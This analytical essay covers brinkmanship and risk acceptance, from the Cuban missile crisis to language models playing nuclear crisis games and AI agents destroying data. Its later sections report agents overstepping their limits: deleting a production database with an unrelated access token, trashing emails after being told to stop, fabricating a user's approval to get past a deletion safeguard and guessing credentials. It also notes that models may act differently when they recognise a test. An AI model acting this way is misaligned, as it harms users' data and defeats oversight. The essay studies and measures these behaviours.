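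A 20% risk is hard to justify with the formula above. If winning is worth 10 and conceding is worth −10, taking the risk makes sense only if nuclear war is no worse than −90, or nine times as bad as conceding.

Kennedy may have thought that conceding was also dangerous. He feared that the Soviets would use missiles in Cuba to force the Western powers out of West Berlin, and Khrushchev did plan to issue an ultimatum over Berlin in November. If conceding carried a 20% chance of a later nuclear war, its expected cost would rise from 10 to 208, and the highest acceptable risk would rise from 2% to about 22%. Judgments of a gamble like this therefore depend on what the agent believed would happen if it gave way, and a leader who exaggerates that danger can make almost any risk look acceptable.

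Dixit and colleagues tried to estimate the risk with a model that treats each of the thirteen days as a round. Either side can concede in any round. If neither does, nuclear war breaks out with a probability that starts at 1%, reaches Kennedy's estimates in the middle of the crisis and rises sharply at the end. The payoff is 1 for winning and −1 for conceding. Each side's payoff from war is between −10 and 0, and the other side doesn't know the exact value. The model gives a chance of disaster of nearly 50% on Saturday, October 27, and nearly 60% over the whole crisis.

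These results depend heavily on the assumptions, which Dixit and colleagues describe as informed guesses. The daily odds of war are an input, so the model can't be used to show that they were high. The model also assumes that nuclear war is at most ten times as bad as conceding. Under the formula for resolve, even the most cautious leader in the model would accept a risk of up to 18% in return for certain victory. Dixit and colleagues got similar results when they set the maximum anywhere from 5 to 20 times as bad as conceding, but even 20 times seems low for a nuclear war. The 60% figure is therefore weak evidence about the actual odds in 1962.

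The history is better evidence that a leader who creates a risk on purpose may not know how large it is. When Kennedy chose to start a blockade, he couldn't include in his estimate a torpedo he had never heard of. Dixit and colleagues advise anyone practicing brinkmanship to start with a small risk, raise it gradually and be ready to reverse quickly. An opponent gains nothing by yielding if the danger continues afterward, and Khrushchev had some reason to doubt that Kennedy could restrain generals like LeMay.

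### Whether leaders really lose control

Schelling's theory relies on events that neither side fully controls. The political scientists Pauly and McDermott object that an accident rarely starts a nuclear war by itself, because a leader still has to decide how to respond unless retaliation is automatic. When Soviet radar detected LeMay's bombers, Khrushchev merely protested to Kennedy.

This brings back the original puzzle, since a rational leader would never make that choice. Pauly and McDermott answer that leaders aren't always rational. A humiliated or vengeful leader might retaliate even when it is suicidal, and an opponent can't rule that out. In the psychological research they cite, anger makes people more willing to take risks and fear makes them less willing. The chance in Schelling's threat may therefore come partly from the leader's own emotions.

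Some historians also doubt that leaders lose control. *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (Hymans, Pauly and colleagues, 2023), a collection of essays, discusses this dispute. It includes the historian Marc Trachtenberg's argument that Germany's leaders did not lose control of events in 1914, although many people believe they did. In his view, the German chancellor gave up on peace and let events take their course. Trachtenberg warned that talk of uncontrollable forces lets politicians escape responsibility for their choices. Yet his study of the Cuban missile crisis, which Powell quotes, supports much of Schelling's theory. He concluded that American officials thought war could start without a deliberate decision, accepted some risk of it, and used that risk to pressure the Soviets.

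Other scholars doubt that brinkmanship achieves much. Matthew Fuhrmann and Todd Sechser call it a myth, and some studies have found that leaders in a crisis usually try to keep control instead of giving it up. Joshua Rovner suggests that brinkmanship may neither win concessions nor cause escalation.

These objections weaken the theory as an explanation of how states win crises, but they make it easier to assign responsibility, because someone who starts a dangerous process and can still stop it accepts the risk again each day they let it continue. An automated system could remove that later choice, making the process much more like Schelling's roulette box. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) mentions experiments suggesting that automation can make nuclear threats more credible because it reduces human control. A government might therefore find an AI agent useful in a crisis because nobody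 could stop it in time.

### Aggression that shortens the danger

Forceful action doesn't always mean that an agent is accepting more risk. Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, models a conventional war that could turn nuclear by accident at any moment. A longer war gives accidents more time to happen, and evenly matched armies tend to fight longer. If the defender wins a conventional war with probability p, the chance that the war turns nuclear is

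n / [n + α / (p × (1 − p))]

where n is the rate of nuclear accidents and α sets how quickly wars end by conventional means. If n is a tenth of α, an evenly matched war has a 2.4% chance of turning nuclear. A war that one side is 90% likely to win has a 0.9% chance.

A state that wants to avoid nuclear war may therefore use overwhelming force to end a conflict quickly. Schram suggests that this helps explain why the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian uprising of 1956 so decisively. The explanation is plausible, but the Soviet Union had other reasons to want a quick victory. The model omits the possibility that a massive attack might itself provoke a nuclear response, which Schram leaves for future research.

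### Language models as nuclear leaders

In February 2026, Payne published a test of how language models behave in such a crisis. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games, including one game for each model against itself. On every turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war, which scored 1,000 on a scale that the models couldn't see.

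The table shows the share of each model's games in which it reached three levels of escalation.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Reached full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when losing. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of choices.

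GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. In games without one, its median peak escalation was 175, roughly the level of nuclear posturing. In games with a deadline, the median was 900, and GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in every one of them. Its win rate rose from 0% to 75%. This is consistent with an agent that gambles when it would otherwise be certain to lose. But the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, some of which also threatened the regime's survival, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of time pressure.

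GPT-5.2 never deliberately chose full nuclear war. Whenever a model took a nuclear action, the game had a 5–15% chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps more severe. This rule caused GPT-5.2's two full nuclear wars by raising its choices of 950 and 725 to 1,000. Some of the paper's footnotes say that GPT-5.2 chose 1,000, but the main text explains that it didn't. Gemini's one full nuclear war was deliberate.

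Payne thinks GPT-5.2's training still restrained it, because it stopped short of the highest level. But full nuclear war was the next step above 950, so any accident at that level would cause it. By choosing 950, GPT-5.2 took a 5–15% chance of the full nuclear war it had avoided choosing. It described its choice of 725 as "controlled" and "strictly limited", which was true of the attack it ordered but not of the risk.

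The threats also rarely worked, with the opponent de-escalating on the next turn after only 25% of nuclear actions. With the values used earlier for winning, conceding and disaster, a 25% chance that the opponent will yield justifies a risk of about 0.5%. The risk at 950 was 10 to 30 times higher. De-escalating isn't the same as conceding the whole crisis, so even this comparison makes the threats look more justified than they were.

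The rules of the game encouraged escalation. The side that took the more severe action gained territory, and enough territory won the game. Nuclear attacks reduced both sides' forces, but the winning conditions didn't include deaths. The instructions also gave the leaders personalities, and one leader had a high tolerance for risk and a taste for dramatic gestures, so a model that played him well would look reckless. Still, all three models had the same rules and took turns playing both leaders, so the differences between them are informative. But 21 games are too few to measure them precisely.

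### Asking the same question five times

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models a much larger set of questions in August 2026. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about crises that might escalate. In these 76, the model advised a real nuclear-armed state and chose between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. The researchers asked every version of each question five times, with the options in random order.

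The models chose a nuclear option in 8% to 23% of their answers about escalation. ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu, had the lowest rate, and GLM, another Chinese model, had the highest. Nearly all of these choices were threats, and every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time.

The benchmark's rates are far lower than Payne's, partly because the benchmark counted individual decisions and Payne counted whole games. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so a model had many chances to use a nuclear weapon. A model with a constant 1.9% chance per decision, the highest rate in the benchmark, would use one at least once in about 26% of 16-turn games. Payne's rates were 64% to 86%, so repeated chances explain only part of the gap. The rest could come from the game's rules, the pressure of a losing position or differences between model versions.

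The answers were also unstable. All five runs gave the same answer on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24% of them, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek switched in this way on 42% of the questions. The same model can therefore look cautious or aggressive depending on which run is examined.

However, a model can answer consistently and still be unsafe. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same answer in all five runs on 72% of the questions, more than any other model. Of all the models, it chose no escalation most often, in 58% of its answers, but it also recommended using nuclear weapons most often.

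The choice of country mattered more than added pressure. On average, the models chose nuclear options 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of this gap may reflect the countries' real policies. Three models chose nuclear options more often when added sentences described a threat to the state's survival and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike, but the increase was at most 8 percentage points. For GPT-5.2, which both studies tested, the increase was about 4 points, much smaller than its change under deadlines in Payne's games. This difference suggests that a single question can miss behavior that appears when a model is losing over many turns.

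Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, so the benchmark doesn't show whether the models are more aggressive than human advisers. Multiple-choice questions also leave out most diplomacy. When the researchers offered "none of the above" in a small sample of escalation questions, models chose it 19% of the time.

### What a crisis game can show

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released newer models than the ones in either study, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems. Payne's games still show how an easy test can mislead, since someone who had seen GPT-5.2 only in games without a deadline would have judged it very restrained.

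A game can't show what a model would do with real weapons. A model may treat nuclear war as a move in a contest, especially when the rules reward it, but refuse the same action if it believes that people would die. It could also be more careful in a game than it would be with real weapons, because it recognizes that it is being tested.

Varying the odds would also work here, as in the test suggested earlier for the grid agent. Researchers could tell a model the accident rate and give full nuclear war a large penalty in the score, then see whether the model stops at a lower level of escalation when accidents are more likely. If a model still chose 950 after reading that this carried a 10% chance of full nuclear war, that would be much better evidence that it had accepted the risk.

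## Adding up the risk of many decisions

A model that rarely uses nuclear weapons in any one decision may still use them at some point in a long game. Much smaller risks add up in the same way. If each decision has a chance p of causing a disaster, independently of the others, then n decisions all go well with probability (1 − p)^n, so

chance of at least one disaster = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose skipping the grid test carries a 1-in-a-million chance of a blackout instead of 1 in 100,000. The expected harm falls to $10,000 and the saving is still $20,000, so a risk-neutral agent that counts the full harm of a blackout skips the test.

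| Tests skipped | Chance of at least one blackout | Total saved | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1% | $200 million | $100 million |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | $2 billion | $1 billion |
| 1 million | 63% | $20 billion | $10 billion |
| 5 million | 99.3% | $100 billion | $50 billion |

### If each decision is worth its risk

A million skipped tests save $20 billion and cause an expected loss of $10 billion. If each decision is worth its risk, the total seems to be too, even though a 63% chance of a blackout sounds like a reason to stop. Anyone who approves each decision but rejects the total has to explain why they judge the two differently.

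Repetition makes the overall gain more certain. After a million skipped tests, there is a 37% chance of no blackout, a 37% chance of exactly one and an 18% chance of two. The savings cover two blackouts, so there is only an 8% chance that the policy loses money, which would take three or more. After 100 million skipped tests, the savings would cover 200 blackouts, and the actual number would almost certainly be between 70 and 130.

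This objection is correct when the savings can cover the losses. A policy is therefore not necessarily wrong just because it is almost certain to lead to at least one disaster. For example, every country that allows driving is practically certain to have road deaths.

The argument requires the agent to count the risk in full every time. An agent that ignores chances below 1 in 10,000 would skip a million tests to save one cent on each. It would save $10,000 in total and take on the same expected loss of $10 billion.

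In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) accepts that a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person may not deserve any thought. But he argues that the same chance of killing a million people does, because it amounts to one expected death. He also argues that tiny chances matter when they are repeated. Suppose nuclear engineers ignore any risk of one in a million or less, and each of 100 reactors has 100 components with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe on any given day. The risk would then be run a million times in 100 days.

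Parfit applies the same reasoning to benefits. If one vote has a 1-in-100-million chance of deciding an American election, and the better candidate would benefit 200 million people, voting is worthwhile when the average benefit per person is more than half the burden of voting on the voter.

Lewis (2023) says in "Most* small probabilities aren't pascalian" that people routinely prevent or insure against one-in-a-million risks. This is a reply to the worry that taking small chances seriously leads to paying the stranger in Pascal's Mugging. Parfit's argument implies that engineers should count each such risk at its true size, not that they should refuse them all. If they do count each one this way, they don't need to account for the total separately, except in certain cases.

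### When the total is worse than its parts

The savings can't make up for every kind of loss. Suppose a disaster would also wipe out everything the agent had saved. After 500,000 skipped tests, the agent has saved $10 billion, so a disaster would cost $20 billion. The expected harm from skipping the next test has risen to $20,000, which equals the saving, so the agent should stop skipping tests. An agent that still estimated the disaster's cost at the original $10 billion would keep skipping them. Human extinction would destroy all past and future gains, and, as with a ruined gambler, there would be no later decisions to recover the loss.

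Each additional risk may also bring a smaller gain. Skipping a test might save $20,000 while the engineers are overworked, then steadily less as their backlog clears, until the millionth skipped test saves nothing. The total saving is then $10 billion, no more than the expected loss. An agent that stopped halfway, when the saving per test had fallen to $10,000, would come out $2.5 billion ahead on average.

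A mistake in the agent's forecasting method can affect every decision at once. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the method understates the risk of a blackout by a factor of ten. The average risk is then 1.45 in a million and the expected harm is $14,500, so skipping one test still looks worthwhile. But the chance of ten or more blackouts in a million decisions is 2.7% if one mistake affects every forecast, compared with about 3 in a million if the mistakes are independent from one test to the next.

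An agent that makes decisions one after another can learn from the results. If exactly one blackout happens in the first 100,000 skipped tests, the chance that the method is faulty rises from 5% to about 18%. The expected harm from skipping rises to about $26,000, so the agent should go back to running the test.

### A hundred copies, one faulty update

Copies that act at the same time can't learn from one another's disasters. Suppose 100 utilities run copies of one model and receive the same software updates, and every copy skips the test each time. Over 10,000 updates, the copies make a million decisions. A fault might depend on local equipment, so that each grid fails independently, or it might be in the update itself, so that all 100 grids fail together.

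| Over a million decisions | Independent faults | Shared faults |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of blackouts | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one blackout | 63% | 1% |
| Grids that fail together | Almost always one | 100 |
| Expected loss if 100 simultaneous blackouts cost $1 trillion | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Expected loss if they cost $5 trillion | $10 billion | $50 billion |

The expected number of blackouts is the same in both columns. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates a model's expected failures by multiplying its failure rate by the number of queries, and cautions that this assumes independent events. However, the expected number is the same whether or not the events are independent, while correlation changes how many failures happen together.

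A hundred simultaneous blackouts would probably cost more than 100 separate ones, because neighboring grids couldn't send power or repair crews and hospitals everywhere would run out of fuel at once. If they cost more than twice as much, the expected loss exceeds the $20 billion that the utilities save by skipping the test, although skipping it is still worthwhile by each utility's own calculation.

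A regulator who limited only the chance of at least one blackout would prefer the shared fault, because it makes that chance 1% instead of 63%. The limit also has to account for the size of the disaster.

Software companies already face this problem. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and the company then began releasing such updates in stages. The utilities could do the same by having one of them install each update a week before the others. This would catch faults that appear within that week, but not those that appear only on the first hot day of summer. Using different models at different utilities would also help, provided the models don't fail in the same situations.

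### How aviation divides a tolerable total

Aviation regulators start with a total and work down to a limit for each kind of failure. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, traces this method to the certification of the Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that failures of aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They then assumed that an airplane had at most 100 potentially catastrophic system failures and gave each an equal share:

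1 in a million × 10% ÷ 100 = 1 in a billion per flight hour

A fleet of 1,000 airplanes, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 25 years, would fly 75 million hours. A possible failure whose hourly probability is exactly at the limit would have about a 7% chance of happening in that time. Even with such a tiny hourly limit, the expected number of accidents would be 7.5 if all 100 possible failures were at the limit.

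Besides setting a numerical limit, the FAA requires that no single failure be able to cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. Multiplying the probabilities of two failures assumes that they are independent, so engineers look for a common cause, such as a fire or a design error, that could disable both systems. If a danger exists only during landing, the airplane has to meet the limit during landing, and engineers can't average the risk over the whole flight.

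Nuclear regulators use a similar chain. In 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set the goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of accidental death. That risk is hard to calculate, so in 1990 the commission approved a simpler benchmark of one case of severe core damage per 10,000 reactor-years. By 1997, its staff had also proposed a limit of one large early release of radioactive material per 100,000 reactor-years.

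If 100 reactors all operated exactly at the core-damage benchmark, the chance of at least one such accident would be 1% a year and 33% over 40 years. The second limit caps the frequency of a large early release at a tenth of the core-damage benchmark. Callan (1997) warned in *Elevation of the Core Damage Frequency Objective to a Fundamental Commission Safety Goal* that a core-damage goal alone could make containing an accident seem less important. Callan also noted that the goals did not cover land contamination, and that annual averages could hide short periods of much higher risk. These targets may change because the NRC is revising its regulations wholesale, including through the proposed rule *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*.

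### A risk budget for AI agents

Suppose regulators will tolerate one regional blackout per century across the 100 grids and allot a tenth of that to AI agents. The agents' budget is then 0.001 expected blackouts a year. If each copy makes 1,000 risky decisions a year, an equal division gives

0.001 / 100,000 = 1 in 100 million per decision

This is a hundredth of the risk in the changed example, so no copy could skip the test. Alternatively, the copies could share the budget and skip 1,000 tests a year between them. The operators could save those skips for emergencies, when skipping a test is worth far more than $20,000.

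A strict budget would require running all 100,000 tests, which would cost $2 billion a year and prevent an expected $1 billion of damage. Running them all makes sense only if the simple total is misleading, for example because a shared fault could black out all 100 grids.

To enforce such a budget, someone would have to count decisions across every company that uses the model. Aviation regulators have an easier task, because they certify a type of airplane, track the whole fleet, and can list the ways an airplane's systems might fail. An AI agent can find shortcuts that nobody has listed, and the FAA doesn't consider it feasible to calculate the probability of error even for a flight crew. The rule against single points of failure is easier to adopt. If the installation software blocks any change without a test record, a blackout requires both a bad decision by the agent and a failure of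 that safeguard.

Testing alone can't establish that the limit has been met. To have 95% confidence that a risk is below p, evaluators need about 3/p trials without a failure, because (1 − p)^(3/p) is about 5%. For a limit of 1 in 100 million, that means about 300 million trials.

### Forecasting failures that tests don't reach

Evaluators may be able to forecast rare failures from near misses. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), researchers mostly at Anthropic measured the probability that each test query would produce a harmful answer, even when the answer the model gave was harmless. They converted each probability p to a score, −log(−log p). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly linearly as the score rises. The researchers fitted a line to the top ten scores and extended it to estimate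 how likely the most dangerous query in a much larger set would be to produce a harmful answer.

The probability of at least one harmful answer is then

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

which is the earlier formula with a different risk for each query. This total can be high even when no single query is very dangerous.

For requests about dangerous chemicals and biological substances, Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time, and 72% of the time across all the sizes they tested. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

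They also forecast misaligned choices, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, in multiple-choice questions. The average error was 5 percentage points. It rose to 14 points when no test prompt had made the misaligned answer more likely than not, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

These results are useful, but the largest extrapolation covered a factor of 1,000, and the method assumes that the test queries resemble those in real use. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that the forecast can be too low when a rare kind of input is missing from the test set. For all eleven models tested on real user prompts marked as toxic, the forecast understated the highest chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word.

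Their solution is to train the model so that its worst failures follow the forecast more closely. This reduced the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60 in a game where a model had to protect a password, and by a factor of 14 in a simple grid world with traps. In the grid world, ordinary training for a higher reward improved the forecast about as much.

Measuring each query's risk can also take thousands of samples. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce that number by altering a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often. They then weight each answer by how much less likely the original model would have been to give it. With 500 samples, they could estimate risks of about 1 in 10,000, and the method generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing. But harmless-looking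 changes in wording could alter the risk by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one prompt is a poor guide to the risk of similar ones.

These methods could forecast how often the grid agent would skip a test, and engineers could estimate the chance that skipping it would cause a blackout. Evaluators should look especially hard for rare situations in which a normally careful agent takes a large risk, because skipping one test with a 1-in-10 chance of a blackout adds as much expected harm as skipping 100,000 tests with a one-in-a-million chance each.

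## Reading the record of destructive actions by AI agents

AI agents working for real users have already destroyed data that nobody asked them to touch. A few incidents from 2026 left records detailed enough to examine whether the agent knew it was taking a risk.

On April 24, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage bookings. The founder, Crane, explains in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was working in staging, a separate copy of the system for testing changes, when some login details didn't match. The agent decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file, which Crane had created for managing web domains, and used the token to send one delete command to Railway,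 the hosting company. The volume turned out to hold the production database and its backups.

The deletion took nine seconds. PocketOS had to go back to a three-month-old backup, while customers arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. According to Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway later recovered the data and now makes every deletion reversible for 48 hours.

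The agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands in git, a program that tracks changes to code, unless the user asked for them. Deleting a volume isn't a git command, though the purpose of the rule clearly covers it. Crane published the deletion command but nothing the agent wrote before running it. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had "guessed" the deletion would affect only staging, and that it hadn't checked.

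Checking would have taken a few seconds, so an agent that noticed even a small chance of destroying a production database, and gave that loss much weight, would have checked first. The agent therefore probably either missed the danger or gave it very little weight, which makes the case poor evidence that it weighed the risk and chose to take it.

### What an apology can show

In February, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked the open-source agent OpenClaw to suggest which of her emails to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to". The agent trashed or archived hundreds of emails without asking, as The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports.

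The agent's notes show that it knew how drastic it was to trash the emails. Screenshots that Willison (2026) describes include the comment "Nuclear option: trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15", with an exception for emails on a list to keep. Yue told it three times from her phone to stop, then had to run to her computer.

The agent may have lost the instruction to wait. According to Yue, her inbox was so large that the software compacted the agent's working memory, replacing earlier text with a shorter version that left out the instruction. That doesn't explain why the agent kept going despite her orders to stop, unless the software held them back until the model had finished.

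Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered being told not to act without approval. It replied, "Yes, I remember, and I violated it", according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026). But her question repeated the instruction, so the reply doesn't show that the agent could still read the original when the deletions began. Compaction may have removed it by then.

An apology is evidence of foresight only if the agent is more likely to write it after foreseeing the harm than after overlooking it. Developers could test this by giving the log to a fresh copy of the model and asking it to explain the deletion. If the copy apologizes in the same way, the original apology probably came from reading the log and is not evidence of what the agent expected beforehand.

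### A deletion during a safety test

In August, Claude deleted developer Sebastien Guillemot's 700 GB data folder, along with a week of work, while testing a safeguard against unwanted deletions. Guillemot had asked Claude Fable for a script to clean up the temporary files that AI agents leave behind. Fable proposed a check for agents that were still running, but Guillemot found it too complicated, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*. Fable then had another copy of itself check the script for faults. Anthropic's software flagged the work as risky and switched it to an older model, Opus 4.8, which ran the test.

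In this case the danger was apparent from the start, but Tom's Hardware attributes the loss to a variable collision, in which a program uses the same name for two different things. The system appears to have made a mistake while trying to avoid the harm, so better engineering would help more than a larger harm weight.

TechRadar's September story *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that Claude Code deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. Its source is a Reddit post that is no longer online, which leaves too little evidence to judge what the agent foresaw.

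None of these losses comes close to a catastrophe. These stories also can't show how often agents destroy things, because people post about deleted databases but rarely about agents that stopped to ask.

### How often agents exceed their instructions

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this more systematically, using 286 tasks based on 44 real cases of agents exceeding their authority. In one task, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum, and the agent can overstep by posting there from the user's account. Four models attempted every task at two levels of reasoning effort, in three agent programs. They exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for one GPT-5.6 Sol setup to 26.6% for one using GLM 5.3.

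These tasks resemble situations in which agents have already gone wrong, so 19.2% is not the rate for ordinary work. The more useful result comes from 91 pairs of tasks in which overstepping directly harmed someone's safety or privacy in one version but not in the other. An agent that weighs harm should overstep less in the harmful version.

| Model | Overstepped when it did direct harm | Overstepped when it did not |
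|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% | 16.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 16.3% | 16.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 17.9% | 24.4% |
| GLM 5.3 | 21.4% | 25.3% |
| All four | 17.9% | 20.8% |

Only Gemini's difference was statistically significant. Of these studies, this one comes closest to separating agents that weigh a danger from those that are indifferent to it or don't notice it, and it gives little evidence that the other three models weighed the danger. But the models may not have recognized the harm, and the test didn't vary how likely the harm was.

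Overall, agents overstepped about as often at high reasoning effort (19.1%) as at low effort (19.3%). If they overstepped mainly because they hadn't thought for long enough, the rate at high effort should have been lower. However, the extra reasoning may have gone into finishing the task rather than considering its limits.

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, found that Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt spelled out what the user had agreed to, but did so in 17.1% of the same scenarios when the prompt left this out. In one scenario, a user asks for a folder to be tidied, and the agent can overstep by deleting the only copy of some production passwords. The reported significance level implies that the 17.1% represents about 13 cases out of 76. With that sample size, finding no cases when the limits were stated is still compatible with a true rate of up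 to 4%.

This suggests that the agent mostly failed to work out the limits, rather than overriding limits it had recognized. But an agent that weighed the user's wishes against the task would also behave better after reading an explicit limit, so the result doesn't rule out this explanation.

The software around the model also makes a large difference. In Qu and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the product. OpenHands, which asks before continuing, had the lowest rates, at 0.2% to 4.5% across models. Three products that are more permissive had rates of 5.4% to 27.7%. *SNARE* (2026), which searches for scenarios that provoke this behavior, reports a rate of 19.51% over 10,000 runs. An overreach rate therefore depends on the model, the product and the tasks, so it can't be read as a measure of the model's attitude to risk.

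In Zhang and colleagues' study, agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs where they consulted the user before finishing, compared with 21.6% of the runs where they didn't. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, the product, the reasoning effort and the type of work. But they didn't assign agents to consult the user, so the agents that did may already have been more careful.

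### Anthropic's tests of its own models

Anthropic tests models directly for destructive actions. In one test, a model has to finish a difficult task under time pressure, with nobody to consult, in a production system simulated by another model. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview did something destructive in 0.3% of runs and gave up too easily in another 0.5%. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* puts the combined rate of these failures at 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, 8.2% for Opus 4.6 (the model in the PocketOS incident) and 0.8% for Mythos Preview. Some of this large drop may come from models giving up less often, rather than from fewer destructive actions.

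Anthropic's June 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5 states that the model still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to reach a user's goal. As with the earlier Mythos Preview, the model's internal activity indicated that it recognized these actions as transgressive at the time.

Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a case in which a deletion required the user's explicit approval, and the model fabricated that approval. The model can't have overlooked the safeguard, because it wrote something to get past it. This is much better evidence of knowing misconduct than any of the apologies, but it shows only that the model knew about the rule. The model may have thought the deletion itself was harmless.

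Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Fable 5.1 and found the model working around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions, or individual model responses. This figure isn't comparable with Zhang and colleagues' 19.2%, which is a share of whole runs on tasks chosen to tempt the agent. A rate of 0.01% still wouldn't be negligible, because it would mean 1,000 cases in ten million completions.

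Training may have taught models some of this behavior. Anthropic found that some of Fable 5.1's training tasks rewarded destructive actions. For example, some tasks began at a login screen, provided no password, and rewarded the model for guessing one. In a later test with the same obstacle, every Claude model in production tried to guess or find credentials in every run. Anthropic judged that about half of its computer-use training environments encouraged or allowed such shortcuts, and temporarily removed those environments. An agent that has learned to get past obstacles this way may do so without considering the consequences.

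The September card also raised Anthropic's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It did so because of greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests, not because of the deletions described here.

### What a log would have to contain

To show that an agent knowingly accepted a risk, a log would have to include everything the model could read when it acted. In Yue's case, that would settle whether the instruction to wait and her later orders to stop had reached the model. The log would also have to include the agent's estimate, written before it acted, of how likely the harm was and how bad it would be, along with the safer options it had considered and the drawbacks it saw in them.

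Even a complete log might not show why a model acted, because the reasoning it writes down may not determine its action. Engineers could get around this by saving the log up to just before the deletion and running the model from that point many times.

Anthropic took internal coding sessions in which a model had done something destructive, cut each one off just before the destructive step, and had Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview choose what to do next. Each model chose a destructive action less than half the time. A deletion recorded in a single log may therefore be just one of several things the agent could easily have done.

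The missing step is to vary the odds. In the PocketOS case, engineers could add a line to the saved log giving the chance that the volume also held production data, with versions that put it at 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100 and 1 in 2.

As in the grid example, if the agent deletes the volume less often as the odds rise, that would show that it weighs the danger. If it stops deleting the volume at all three odds, it had probably overlooked the danger earlier, or it now suspects a test.

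About 90 reruns of each version would usually be enough to detect a fall in the deletion rate from 50% to 30%. A control version should add a neutral line of the same length, in case any extra text changes what the agent does. Companies would have to keep the log and the exact model, since a newer model might act differently.
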